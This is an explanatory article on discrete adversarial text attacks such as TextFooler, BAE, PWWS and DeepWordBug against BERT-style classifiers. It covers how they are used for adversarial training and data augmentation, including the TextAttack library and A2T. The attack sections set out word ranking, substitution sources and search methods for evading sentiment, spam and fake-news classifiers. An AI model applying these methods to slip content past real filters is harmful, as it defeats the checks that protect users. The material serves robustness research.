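# Adversarial training and data augmentation with discrete text attacks

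## Adversarial examples in text and the idea of training on them

An adversarial example in text is an edited passage that a model gets wrong although the correct label has not changed. A discrete text attack makes such examples by altering words, characters or tokens until the model errs. In adversarial training, developers collect the edited passages, attach the correct labels and train the model on them, usually together with the original data. The idea came from image recognition. Researchers in natural language processing did most of the founding work on the text version between 2018 and 2021, using models that classify film reviews, news items and pairs of sentences.

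In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a five-word film review. A sentiment model built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. Changing "perfect" to "spotless" makes the model label the review as negative, with a confidence that rounds to 100%, although no human reader would take the new version for a complaint.

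A classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels and gives each label a confidence score. An embedding is the vector of numbers the model uses to represent a word or token. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct label, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope is how fast the loss rises or falls when that number changes slightly.

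### Why image methods do not carry over

Images are easy to attack because they are already grids of numbers. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, keeping the shift too small for anyone to notice. The attacked image is x′ = x + Δx, where the length of Δx stays below some small ε.

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that it is unclear how to add a small perturbation to a sentence or measure its size. There is no way to add 0.01 to the word "perfect", and the norms that measure distance between images do not measure distance between texts. Gao and colleagues instead used edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turns one text into the other.

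One workaround is to move a word's embedding along the gradient, then pick the real word nearest to the result. Gao and colleagues warn that this can produce an irrelevant word, because closeness between embeddings does not guarantee closeness in meaning. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, add that image methods change all the pixels at once, whereas a sentence with every word replaced by a neighbour looks odd to readers. Even a single replacement can change the right answer. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that guesses the gender of the person in a text. If an attacker changes "she" to "he" and the model changes its prediction to match, the new prediction is correct and the attack has failed.

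So text attacks search among discrete edits. Gradients play a smaller role, though an attacker with access to the model's internals can use them to find the words that matter most. (Other work perturbs the embeddings and never converts them back into words.) Most of the attacks below are black-box attacks, which need only the model's confidence scores. Each run of the model on a candidate text is one query, and an attack's efficiency is usually measured in queries.

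### The four components of an attack

Morris and colleagues present a software library that builds every attack from a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. TextFooler, which found "spotless", shows how these four parts fit together. It comes from *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019).

The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. TextFooler succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while an attack on a translation system might aim for an output that shares no words with the original translation. The transformation proposes edits. TextFooler's transformation proposes replacing a word with one of up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in "counter-fitted" embeddings, which other researchers had adjusted so that neighbours are synonyms. Ordinary embeddings tend to place opposites close together because they occur in similar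 contexts.

Constraints then discard bad proposals. Jin and colleagues required the original word and its replacement to have the same part of speech and word vectors with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They also set a minimum similarity between the old and new sentences, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. The transformation and the constraints together define the attack space, the set of edited versions the attack may produce.

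The search method decides what to try and in which order. TextFooler deletes each word in turn, records how far the model's confidence in the correct label changes, and ranks the words by that change. It then works down the list. If any substitutes for the current word flip the label, the attack keeps the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original and stops. If none do, it keeps the substitute that lowers the confidence most and moves on. Much of the attack's success depends on this ranking. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews to 11.5% with it, but accuracy was still 68.3% when they altered the same share of words chosen at random.

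Some such shortcut is unavoidable. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, give the size of the search space for a text of N words with M possible substitutes each:

(M + 1)^N − 1

Each position can hold the original word or any of M substitutes, and the final −1 excludes the unchanged text. The five-word review with two substitutes per word has 3⁵ − 1 = 242 versions, few enough to try them all. A 20-word review with two substitutes per word has about 3.5 billion. With 50 substitutes per word, TextFooler's upper limit, it has about 1.4 × 10³⁴. Constraints reduce these larger numbers, but still leave too many versions for an attacker to try them all.

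A greedy search, which replaces one word at a time and never revisits a choice, tries at most about M × N substitutes, as Li, Xu and colleagues (2021) note in *Searching for an Effective Defender*. That is 1,000 trials for the 20-word review, and TextFooler averaged 166 queries on reviews of about that length. However, a greedy search can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists.

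### Eight attacks

The attacks that recur in this literature differ mostly in where they get their substitutes. DeepWordBug, by Gao and colleagues, only makes typos, such as changing "Artist" to "Artsit". Many classifiers of the time had a fixed vocabulary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" embedding, so a typo in an important word could hide that word from the classifier. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) combined typos with synonyms. For each important word, the attack tries five edits: inserting a space inside the word, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, substituting a look-alike character (as in "fo0lish") and replacing the word with a neighbour from an embedding space. It keeps the edit that lowers the classifier's confidence most. On long documents, it ranks the sentences first to save queries.

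*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren et al., 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that takes synonyms from the WordNet thesaurus and orders the words in a text by saliency, a measure of each word's weight in the prediction. A thesaurus offers few substitutes. Zang and colleagues found no WordNet synonym for "pie", and an average of about three substitutes per word across their datasets. Their attack, PSO, uses HowNet, a knowledge base that labels words with elementary units of meaning (sememes), and treats words with matching labels as interchangeable. This gave 11 to 14 substitutes per word, and more than 60 for "pie", including "cheese", "ham" and "chocolate". Such substitutes need not be synonyms, but the correct sentiment label will usually stay the same after the replacement.

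Two attacks use BERT to propose words. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks a word and uses BERT to fill the gap, or uses BERT to insert an extra word next to it. The results fit the grammar but can reverse the meaning. For "the food was good", BERT may well offer "bad" in place of "good", so Garg and Ramakrishnan filter the candidates with a sentence encoder. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word in place while BERT predicts alternatives, because, they argue, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well, and BERT would have to run again for each masked word. For sentiment tasks, they also remove antonyms.

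The attacks also differ in whether they search greedily or keep many candidates. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues maintains 60 edited versions of a text for up to 20 generations. In each generation, it favours the versions that come closest to the wrong label, combines pairs of them word by word and makes a further substitution in the results. It succeeded on a review that began "This movie had terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". Replacing "terrible" with "horrific" and "horrifying", along with two milder swaps elsewhere, changed the prediction from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8% confidence. Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) moves a swarm of candidate sentences towards the best versions found so far.

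| Attack | What it edits | Where substitutes come from | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | Neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings | Greedy, ranked by deleting words |
| BAE | Words, replaced or inserted | BERT's guesses for a masked position | Greedy, ranked by deleting words |
| PWWS | Words | WordNet synonyms | Greedy, ranked by saliency |
| PSO | Words | HowNet words with matching sememes | Particle swarm |
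| BERT-Attack | Words and parts of words | BERT's predictions with the word visible | Greedy, ranked by masking words |
| TextBugger | Characters and words | Typos, look-alikes, embedding neighbours | Greedy, sentences first, then words |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | Letter swaps, substitutions, deletions, insertions | Greedy, ranked by word scores |
| Genetic attack | Words | Counter-fitted neighbours that a language model accepts | Genetic algorithm |

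Searches that keep many candidates find more adversarial examples than greedy searches, but they tend to need more queries to the model. Zang and colleagues gave a swarm search and a greedy search the same HowNet substitutes and attacked BERT on film reviews from IMDB, the Internet Movie Database. The swarm search succeeded on 98.7% of the reviews and the greedy search on 80.5%. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues report that the genetic attack, which also keeps many candidates, averaged 6,493 queries per IMDB review (on a sample of only 50 texts), compared with 1,134 for TextFooler and 454 for BERT-Attack, which are both greedy. The lower query counts are a reason to prefer greedy attacks for generating thousands of training examples.

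### From attack to training objective

Ideally, training would find the parameters that do best against the worst edit in the attack space. This is the min-max idea:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over x′ in S(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a training text, y for its correct label, S(x) for the attack space around x, and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For discrete text the inner problem is out of reach, since it means finding the single worst case among something like 10³⁴ candidates. In practice the defender makes do with whatever the attack returns. Yoo and Qi write the practical objective as

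minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + α × L(θ, A(θ, x, y), y) ]

where A(θ, x, y) is the adversarial example that the attack produces from x. The first term is the loss on clean data and keeps the model good at ordinary text. The second is the loss on attacked data, and α sets its weight. Suppose the loss on a review is 0.1 and the loss on its attacked version is 2.0. With α = 1, the value that Yoo and Qi used, the total is 2.1 and nearly all the pressure to change comes from the attacked version; with α = 0.1 the total is 0.3 and a third of it comes from the clean one.

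The practical objective is weaker than the ideal. TextFooler and similar attacks stop once the predicted label flips, so they find an example that the model misclassifies, but rarely the worst one. When the greedy search fails, the defender learns nothing about the adversarial examples the search missed.

Because A(θ, x, y) depends on θ, an edit that fools the model at one point in training may not fool it a thousand steps later. Offline augmentation ignores this. The developer attacks a trained model once, adds the results to the training set and trains again. Online augmentation repeats the attack during training so that the examples follow the model's changing weaknesses. This is closer to the formula but can be prohibitively slow. Alzantot and colleagues measured 43.5 seconds per successful attack on a film review, using one graphics processor of the time. At that rate, one pass over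 the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB would take about twelve and a half days.

### What the robustness figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test examples that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack, which some papers call robust accuracy, is the share of test examples that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacked examples for which the attack turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. Papers differ in which of these they report, so it helps to be able to convert between them.

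Take the BERT news classifier that Li and colleagues attacked with TextFooler in their comparison of defences. Its clean accuracy was 94.5% and the attack success rate was 79.6%. The attack has no need to touch the texts that the model already gets wrong, so the survivors are the 20.4% of correct predictions that withstood it:

94.5% × (1 − 0.796) ≈ 19.3%

The measured accuracy under attack was 19.1%. This differs slightly from the converted figure because Li and colleagues computed clean accuracy on the whole test set but ran the attack on 1,000 sampled texts. The conversion also makes gains harder to underestimate. For this classifier, reducing the success rate from 80% to 60% doubles the accuracy under attack from about 19% to 38%.

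These figures depend on what the attacker is allowed to do as well as on the model. Li and colleagues allowed changes to at most 30% of the words in a news item and capped the number of queries. Jin and colleagues set neither limit when they ran TextFooler on a BERT classifier for the same news dataset, and accuracy under attack was 12.5%. Another measure is the average number of queries an attack needs, on the reasoning that a model is more robust if it takes more queries to break.

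### Replayed examples and fresh attacks

There are two ways to test whether adversarial training worked. One is to run the retrained model on the edited texts that fooled the original model and count how many it now gets right. The other is to run a new attack on the retrained model, as a real attacker would, so that the search can look for the model's current weaknesses.

In 2018, Alzantot and colleagues generated 1,000 adversarial examples from the IMDB training set, added them to the training data and trained a new sentiment model from scratch. The new model classified those examples with nearly 100% accuracy, but it was no more robust than the original model to new attacks on the test set. The 1,000 examples were few compared with the 25,000 training reviews, so the result does not show that the method must fail. It does show that high accuracy on the adversarial examples used in training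 is little evidence of robustness to new attacks.

The same gap appears with much more adversarial training. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on IMDB with fresh adversarial examples in every round of adversarial training, then tested it on 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinarily trained BERT. The adversarially trained model classified 94% of them correctly, but new TextFooler attacks against it still succeeded 66.0% of the time, down from 85.0% for the ordinary model. On a set of shorter film reviews, the adversarially trained model classified 58% of the old adversarial examples correctly, and the success rate of new attacks fell only from 91.6% to 90.6%.

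Jin and colleagues added TextFooler's examples to BERT's training data, then ran a new attack on the retrained model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on short film reviews, and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. The retrained model was still wrong on more than four in five texts under attack.

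Replay overstates how well a defence works, partly because adversarial examples are specific to the model that the attacker searched against. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT and gave them to two older kinds of neural network, neither of which had been adversarially trained. Those networks classified 84% and 85% of the reviews correctly. Much of a high replay score may therefore arise simply because the retrained model is a different model.

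## Generating extra training data with an attack library

In 2018 or 2019, researchers who wanted to train on text attacks usually had to adapt code written for a single paper or reimplement the attack from its description. Morris and colleagues released the TextAttack library in 2020 to make this unnecessary. It began with 16 attacks from the literature, and the current release (version 0.3.11, August 2026) lists 21, including the eight described above.

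The library can generate extra training data in two ways. Augmentation edits texts without querying the model being trained, so it doesn't check whether the model gets them wrong. Adversarial training runs a full attack against the model to find edited texts it gets wrong, then trains the model on them. In both cases, each edited text keeps the original text's label.

### Augmentation without a target model

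Augmentation reuses only an attack's transformation and constraints. It has no goal function, so it doesn't check whether an edited text fools a model, and it has no search method, so it makes no model queries. Version 0.3.11 of the library includes eight ready-made augmentation recipes.

| Recipe | How it edits a text |
|---|---|
| wordnet | Replaces words with WordNet synonyms |
| embedding | Replaces words with neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings |
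| charswap | Substitutes, deletes, inserts and swaps characters |
| eda | Combines word insertions, substitutions and deletions |
| checklist | Changes names, places and numbers, and expands or contracts phrases such as "do not" |
| clare | Uses a language model to replace, insert or merge words |
| back_trans | Translates the text into another language and back |
| back_transcription | Turns the text into speech and transcribes it |

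The library's documentation works through an example with five film reviews. The user puts the reviews in a spreadsheet, with a label of 1 for positive or 0 for negative beside each. The user then makes four choices: the recipe (here, embedding), the share of words to change (10%), the number of new versions per review (two) and whether to keep the originals in the output (no). The library picks words in each review, looks up their neighbours, discards any neighbour with a cosine similarity below 0.8, makes the swaps and copies the label. Five reviews become ten new rows. One review produces these two:

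| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Original | take care of my cat offers a refreshingly different slice of asian cinema | 1 |
| New row | take care of my cat offerings a pleasantly several slice of asia cinema | 1 |
| New row | taking care of my cat offers a pleasantly different slice of asiatic kino | 1 |

Each new row changes four of the 13 words, or 31% instead of the 10% the settings suggest, and the first row is no longer grammatical. In another of the ten rows, the recipe replaces "cannot" with "significant", which removes a negation. The label is still correct because the rest of that review is full of praise, but the procedure has no check that would have caught a wrong label.

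Augmentation can still be useful when data are scarce. Morris and colleagues trained a small convolutional network (an older type of model that detects short patterns of words) on sets of film reviews of different sizes. The eda and embedding recipes helped most when there were very few reviews. The experiment measured ordinary performance, not robustness.

Users can also build their own recipe from any transformation and set of constraints. For example, a recipe can delete a random character and return five versions of each sentence. Version 0.3.10 added a function for augmenting prompts, according to QData's *Releases*, the change log on the library's GitHub page. The function edits an instruction to a large language model and collects the model's response to each version. In an example from Morris and colleagues' documentation, a small model receives three rewordings of a request to classify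 "This movie is great!" and outputs "positive" each time.

### Running an attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training uses all four components of an attack. The model first trains on the clean texts for a number of epochs, or passes through the data. The library then attacks the model on each training text, replaces the clean dataset with the attacked one and continues training, repeating the attack at intervals. This is online augmentation, although in the version that Morris and colleagues described in 2020, the model stops training on the clean texts after the first epochs.

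For example, TextFooler changes the review "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor", which becomes a new training row, still labelled positive. The embedding recipe might have produced the same row, but only by chance. Once the model has learnt to classify this row correctly, the next round of attacks has to find a different edit.

The user chooses the attack, how many epochs to train on clean data, and how often to repeat the attack. Each attack recipe also has its own limits. In the recipe for the genetic attack, Morris and colleagues allow changes to at most 20% of the words. They consider eight neighbours for each word and keep the four that a language model ranks highest. The recipe never changes the same word twice, and it doesn't change common words such as "the". The library stores the model's output for every text it has tried, which makes the genetic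 attack five times faster.

At first, users could run adversarial training only from the command line, with limited control over the details. Version 0.3.0 added Trainer, a component that works with a user's own model and dataset. Version 0.3.4 added A2T, an attack that Yoo and Qi designed for use during training.

Morris and colleagues tried adversarial training on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, with 3,000 samples from SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. After 20 epochs of training against TextFooler, accuracy under a TextFooler attack rose from 2.2% to 29.6%, but accuracy on clean text fell from 77.3% to 61.9%. Clean accuracy fell less with DeepWordBug, to 73.2% after 75 epochs, while accuracy under that attack rose from 23.5% to 44.7%. Clean accuracy probably fell partly because the later epochs leave out the clean texts, so the model is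 no longer trained to classify ordinary text correctly.

### Offline augmentation, step by step

Most of the early experiments used neither route. They relied on offline augmentation, which takes five steps:

1. The developer trains a model on the clean data.
2. The developer attacks this model on some or all of the training texts.
3. The developer keeps each edited text that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, and gives it the label of the original text.
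4. The developer adds these examples to the clean data.
5. The developer trains a new model on the combined set, often from scratch.

TextAttack's ordinary attack command can do the second step and write the results to a spreadsheet. The user has to specify the training texts, because the library loads test or validation texts by default for its pretrained models.

The weak point is that the third step selects examples that fool the old model, but the fifth produces a new model, which those examples may not fool. *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed the size of this effect without any adversarial training. Si, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same clean data, changing only the random seed, which determines chance elements of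 training such as the order of the examples. The two new models classified 45% and 46% of the old attacked texts correctly. On IMDB, the first model's accuracy under attack was 3.5%, and the new models scored 77% and 76% on the same texts.

The new models were no more robust. When Si and colleagues ran TextFooler again on each of them, accuracy fell to between 1.6% and 3.5% on the two datasets. Each model had its own weaknesses, and the old examples did not cover most of them.

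In offline augmentation, a new model would presumably also classify many of the added examples correctly without training on them. Training on these examples would improve it little, and the set may lack examples that exploit the model's own weaknesses. Repeating the attack during training might help, although Si and colleagues got worse results when they generated new examples at every epoch.

### The first retraining experiments

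The results from 2018 to 2020 conflict, in large part because researchers tested the retrained models in different ways. Alzantot and colleagues found no added robustness when they ran a new attack on the retrained model.

In 2019, Ren and colleagues generated 4,000 adversarial examples from IMDB with PWWS, their thesaurus attack, and added growing numbers of them to the training data of a convolutional network. Before retraining, PWWS had cut this network's accuracy from 86.6% to 5.5%. Retraining improved accuracy on clean text, and accuracy on adversarial examples kept rising as they added more. However, Si and colleagues list this among the experiments that tested every model on one fixed set of adversarial examples. On such a test, changing only the random seed can produce a large gain. When they varied the number of examples in their own method and ran new attacks each time, adding more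 did not reliably help.

Jin and colleagues attacked their retrained BERT again and found modest gains. The attack also had to change more words, on average 21.0% of those in a film review, up from 16.7% before retraining, and 20.1% in the sentence pairs, up from 18.5%.

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports the broadest of the early experiments. Its attack replaces whole sentences with paraphrases and then changes up to 20% of the words, using gradients to choose up to five words at a time. The paper also proves that, for two simplified kinds of classifier, a greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of edits. This gives some reason to think greedy attacks can find strong training examples, though the proof does not cover full-scale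 models.

Lei and colleagues attacked a random 20% of the training texts in three datasets, or roughly 1,000 news articles, 13,600 emails and 112,000 Yelp reviews. They added the adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels and retrained two types of network.

| Model and task | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, fake news | 93.3% → 94.5% | 16.5% → 32.7% |
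| LSTM, spam | 99.7% → 99.5% | 31.1% → 50.1% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 96.4% → 97.3% | 30.0% → 46.7% |
| Convolutional, fake news | 93.1% → 93.8% | 35.4% → 40.0% |
| Convolutional, spam | 99.1% → 99.2% | 48.6% → 54.2% |
| Convolutional, Yelp | 93.6% → 94.9% | 23.1% → 44.4% |

Clean accuracy rose in five of the six cases, and accuracy under attack rose in all six, by 5 to 21 percentage points. Lei and colleagues do not say whether they measured accuracy under attack after retraining with new attacks or with the old examples. If they reused the old examples, retraining alone might account for gains of this size.

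Si and colleagues removed this doubt in 2020 by running a new attack on each retrained model. Offline augmentation with TextFooler raised BERT's accuracy under that attack from 3.0% to 9.0% on SST-2 and from 1.6% to 3.1% on IMDB. The gain was much larger on a news dataset, where the accuracy of RoBERTa, a more heavily trained relative of BERT, rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. With PWWS, though, RoBERTa became slightly less robust on both film-review datasets, and its accuracy under attack on IMDB fell from 28.1% to 24.8%.

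Even a new attack is a weak test if it is the same kind of attack that produced the training data. Alzantot et al., Jin et al. and Lei et al. each tested retrained models only with their own attack. Ren et al. used several, but the rival attacks they used all took substitutes from WordNet, as PWWS does. A model can pass such a test by learning the substitutes that the attack favours. For example, if hundreds of added reviews use "spotless" as praise, the model will learn that "spotless" is a positive word, but it will learn nothing about misspellings such as "perfcet".

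Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM against DeepWordBug. After 20 epochs, its accuracy under that attack rose from 23.5% to 35.1%, but its accuracy under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, rose only from 2.2% to 4.8%. A developer who tested the model only with DeepWordBug would have missed how easily synonyms still fooled it.

### Mixing clean and attacked examples

Even thousands of adversarial examples are a tiny fraction of the attack space. Si and colleagues tried to get more out of each one with a method called MixADA, which creates new training points between existing ones. It adapts mixup, a technique from image recognition that blends two images and their labels:

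x̂ = λ × xᵢ + (1 − λ) × xⱼ

ŷ = λ × yᵢ + (1 − λ) × yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors that represent two training texts, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Labels are vectors too, with (1, 0) for positive and (0, 1) for negative. If xᵢ is a clean positive review, xⱼ is an attacked negative review and λ is 0.7, the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3), so the model should give the mixed point a 70% chance of being positive. If the method mixes a positive review with its own attacked version, the label remains (1, 0), so the model learns to give the same answer for the points between them.

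Words cannot be blended, so MixADA mixes the vectors that BERT computes from them. BERT has 12 layers, each of which produces a new set of vectors. MixADA runs both texts as far as layer 7, 9 or 12, chosen at random, and mixes their vectors there. One version mixes the vectors of all the tokens, and another mixes only the single vector that BERT uses to summarise the text. Any two examples can form a pair, whether clean or attacked, so a thousand texts make 499,500 pairs. Each pair can be mixed in a continuous range of proportions without running another attack.

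The training loss has two parts:

L = loss on the clean and attacked texts + loss on the mixed points

The first part is the usual classification loss on the offline training set. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities are from the mixed label.

λ determines how far the new points are from real examples. *Adapters Mixup* (2024), which builds on this method, shows that mixing a clean text with its own attacked version leaves only the clean text when λ is 1 and only the attacked text when λ is 0. Si and colleagues drew λ from a distribution that they could concentrate near 0 and 1 or near the middle, and found no setting that was best on every dataset.

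Si and colleagues describe MixADA as covering more of the attack space. This claim is loose, because a mixed vector need not correspond to any text that an attacker could write. The hope is that some mixed vectors are close to edited texts that the attack never found. Si and colleagues left a theoretical account to future work, but in their experiments, models trained with MixADA were more robust to new attacks than models trained with offline augmentation alone.

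### Several kinds of edit in one training set

Developers still use the offline procedure, now sometimes with a wider range of edits. destroR, a pipeline from November 2025 for attacking and training classifiers of Bangla text, makes adversarial examples by paraphrasing whole sentences, translating them into another language and back, or masking a word and using a language model to fill the gap. It compares sentence vectors and rejects versions whose meaning appears to have changed too much.

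The developers fine-tuned five language models on four datasets. They trained each model on paraphrases, back-translations or a combination of all the attack types, then attacked the trained models with TextFooler, BAE and three attacks of their own. The table gives average success rates for the attacks, so lower is better.

| Attack on the trained model | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all types |
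|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

The combined set gave the lowest or joint lowest success rate for every attack, but the differences were at most 4.5 percentage points, and the developers used only one random seed. They also had no matching results for the models before adversarial training, so the figures can be used to rank the three training sets but not to measure how much robustness each one added.

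The word-swap attack almost always failed here, although it had succeeded on 26% to 31% of texts in an earlier trial against a single classifier. The developers also saw it fail almost completely on the training texts, so it can't have added many examples to the combined set. They attribute the failures to the multilingual model that proposes replacement words, because it rarely offers a Bangla word that both fits and changes the prediction.

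The attack's success depended more on the language model than on the training set. Averaged over the three training sets, BAE succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT, one of the two models built specifically for Bangla.

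## A2T: an attack made cheap enough for training

Online augmentation needs new adversarial examples in every round of training, so the speed of the attack limits how much augmentation a developer can do. A2T ("Attacking to Training"), which Yoo and Qi published in 2021, is a simpler attack similar to TextFooler. It uses faster methods for two slow steps, ranking the words and checking that the meaning is preserved.

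### Why earlier attacks were slow

TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn, which takes one query per word before the attack tries any substitutes. The average IMDB review has more than 200 words, so ranking alone takes over 200 queries.

TextFooler and BAE use the Universal Sentence Encoder to check that a changed sentence keeps its meaning, and the encoder can take up to 9GB of memory on a graphics processor (GPU). Training BERT also needs a lot of GPU memory, and Yoo and Qi concluded that a single GPU could not train the model and run such an attack at the same time.

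A year earlier, in *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) had measured how much the success rate falls when the ranking uses fewer queries. Most papers had introduced a new search method together with a new attack space, so readers could not tell which had raised the success rate. Yoo and colleagues kept the attack space fixed and changed only the search. The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp reviews, the longest texts they used, with two sources of substitutes. The query counts are averages per successful attack.

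| Search method | Success, counter-fitted neighbours | Queries | Success, HowNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy, no ranking | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Beam search, eight candidates | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
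| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

Greedy search without a ranking tries every substitute for every word, makes the best change and starts again. Beam search does the same for several candidates at once. The computation both need grows with the square of the text's length, while with a ranking it grows only in proportion to the length. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommended ranked searches for long texts and for anyone short of time, and they named adversarial training as a task where a faster search may be worth a lower success rate.

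Ranking words by gradient worked as well as ranking them by deletion, with less than a third of the queries, when the substitutes were counter-fitted neighbours, but it did 14 percentage points worse with HowNet, which offers many more substitutes. Gradient ranking is therefore worth using only in some attack spaces, including the one A2T uses.

Random order also did surprisingly well. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, traced this to the benchmark's constraints. Yoo and colleagues had required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between a word and its substitute, and at that threshold the average word in the counter-fitted embeddings has 0.72 neighbours. With so few options, it hardly matters how the attack chooses among them. On short film reviews, Berger and colleagues tried an attack that picks both the words and the substitutes at random and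 can change a word more than once. It succeeded on 17.3% of the reviews with 15 queries each, while ranking by deletion succeeded on 17.0% with 30 queries each.

Berger and colleagues meant this as a criticism, since the constraints were too strict to compare search methods meaningfully. But it is useful to a developer who wants training data, because under strict constraints a crude ranking works almost as well as a more careful one.

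### How A2T edits a text

A2T replaces the deletions with a single gradient computation. The importance of the word xᵢ is

I(xᵢ) = ‖∇L(θ, x, y)‖₁, with the gradient taken with respect to eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the embedding of xᵢ and L is the loss, as before. The bars with the subscript 1 mean that we add up the absolute values of the slopes in the gradient. If an embedding had three numbers with slopes of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.1, the word would score 0.8. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages the scores of the pieces.

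One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give every word's score, whether the text has 20 words or 300. The attacker needs access to the model's internals, which a developer training the model already has. The score is only an approximation because it measures the effect of a tiny shift in a word's embedding, and substituting another word shifts the embedding much further.

The attack then works down the ranking as TextFooler does, trying up to 20 substitutes for each word. These substitutes are the word's nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings, and Yoo and Qi precomputed and stored them. The attack fails when it has no more words to try or reaches its query limit.

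| | TextFooler | A2T |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | One query per word | One gradient computation |
| Neighbours considered per word | Up to 50 | Up to 20 |
| Minimum similarity of the two words | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Part of speech | Must match | Must match |
| Sentence check | Universal Sentence Encoder | DistilBERT, minimum similarity 0.9 |
| Share of words it may change | No limit | 10% |

DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version of BERT. A2T uses a DistilBERT model further trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. This model needs about a tenth as much memory as the Universal Sentence Encoder.

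During training, Yoo and Qi limited each attack to 200 queries. Ranking words by deletion could use all of them on an average IMDB review before the attack substituted any words. A2T can also reach the limit, since it can change up to 23 words in a 230-word review, and trying 20 neighbours for each would take 460 queries. For testing, Yoo and Qi raised the limit to 2,000.

### The training loop

The model first trains for one epoch on clean data, followed by three adversarial epochs. Before each of these, the procedure does the following:

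1. It shuffles the training texts, so that it does not attack the same ones every time.
2. It attacks them one after another with the current model as the target, and keeps the edited texts that fool it.
3. It stops when the number of adversarial examples equals 20% of the training set, or when it has attacked every text.
4. It adds the examples to the clean data, and the model trains on both for one epoch.

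On IMDB, Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 reviews, held back 5,000, and aimed to generate 4,000 adversarial examples per epoch. They kept the clean reviews in the training set throughout, unlike the first version of the TextAttack library's training command.

In image recognition, developers usually generate new adversarial examples for every batch, the small group of inputs used for each parameter update. A2T generates them once per epoch, so that the GPU can alternate between running the attack and training the model. However, the examples can become outdated as the model changes over the hundreds of updates in an epoch.

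The procedure skips failed attacks and moves on to the next text, so it needs more attempts to produce the same number of examples against a more robust model. If the attack succeeds on fewer than one text in five, the procedure runs out of texts before it reaches the 20% target. After training, A2T's success rate on test texts was between 11.5% and 15.6% for BERT on all four of Yoo and Qi's datasets, even with the higher query limit, so the later rounds probably fell short of the target.

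### What an epoch costs

Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews, with BERT as the target. TextFooler took 17,268 seconds, nearly five hours. Replacing its deletions with the gradient ranking cut this to 8,760 seconds. The full A2T attack took 5,988 seconds, about 6 seconds per review, and the ranking accounted for three-quarters of the saving over TextFooler.

They did not report how long a whole epoch took, but we can estimate it roughly from these figures. Before training, A2T succeeded on 42.9% of IMDB test reviews. At that rate, collecting 4,000 adversarial examples would take about 9,300 attempts.

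| Model under attack | Success rate | Reviews attacked | Examples found | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT before adversarial training | 42.9% | 9,324 | 4,000 | 15.5 hours |
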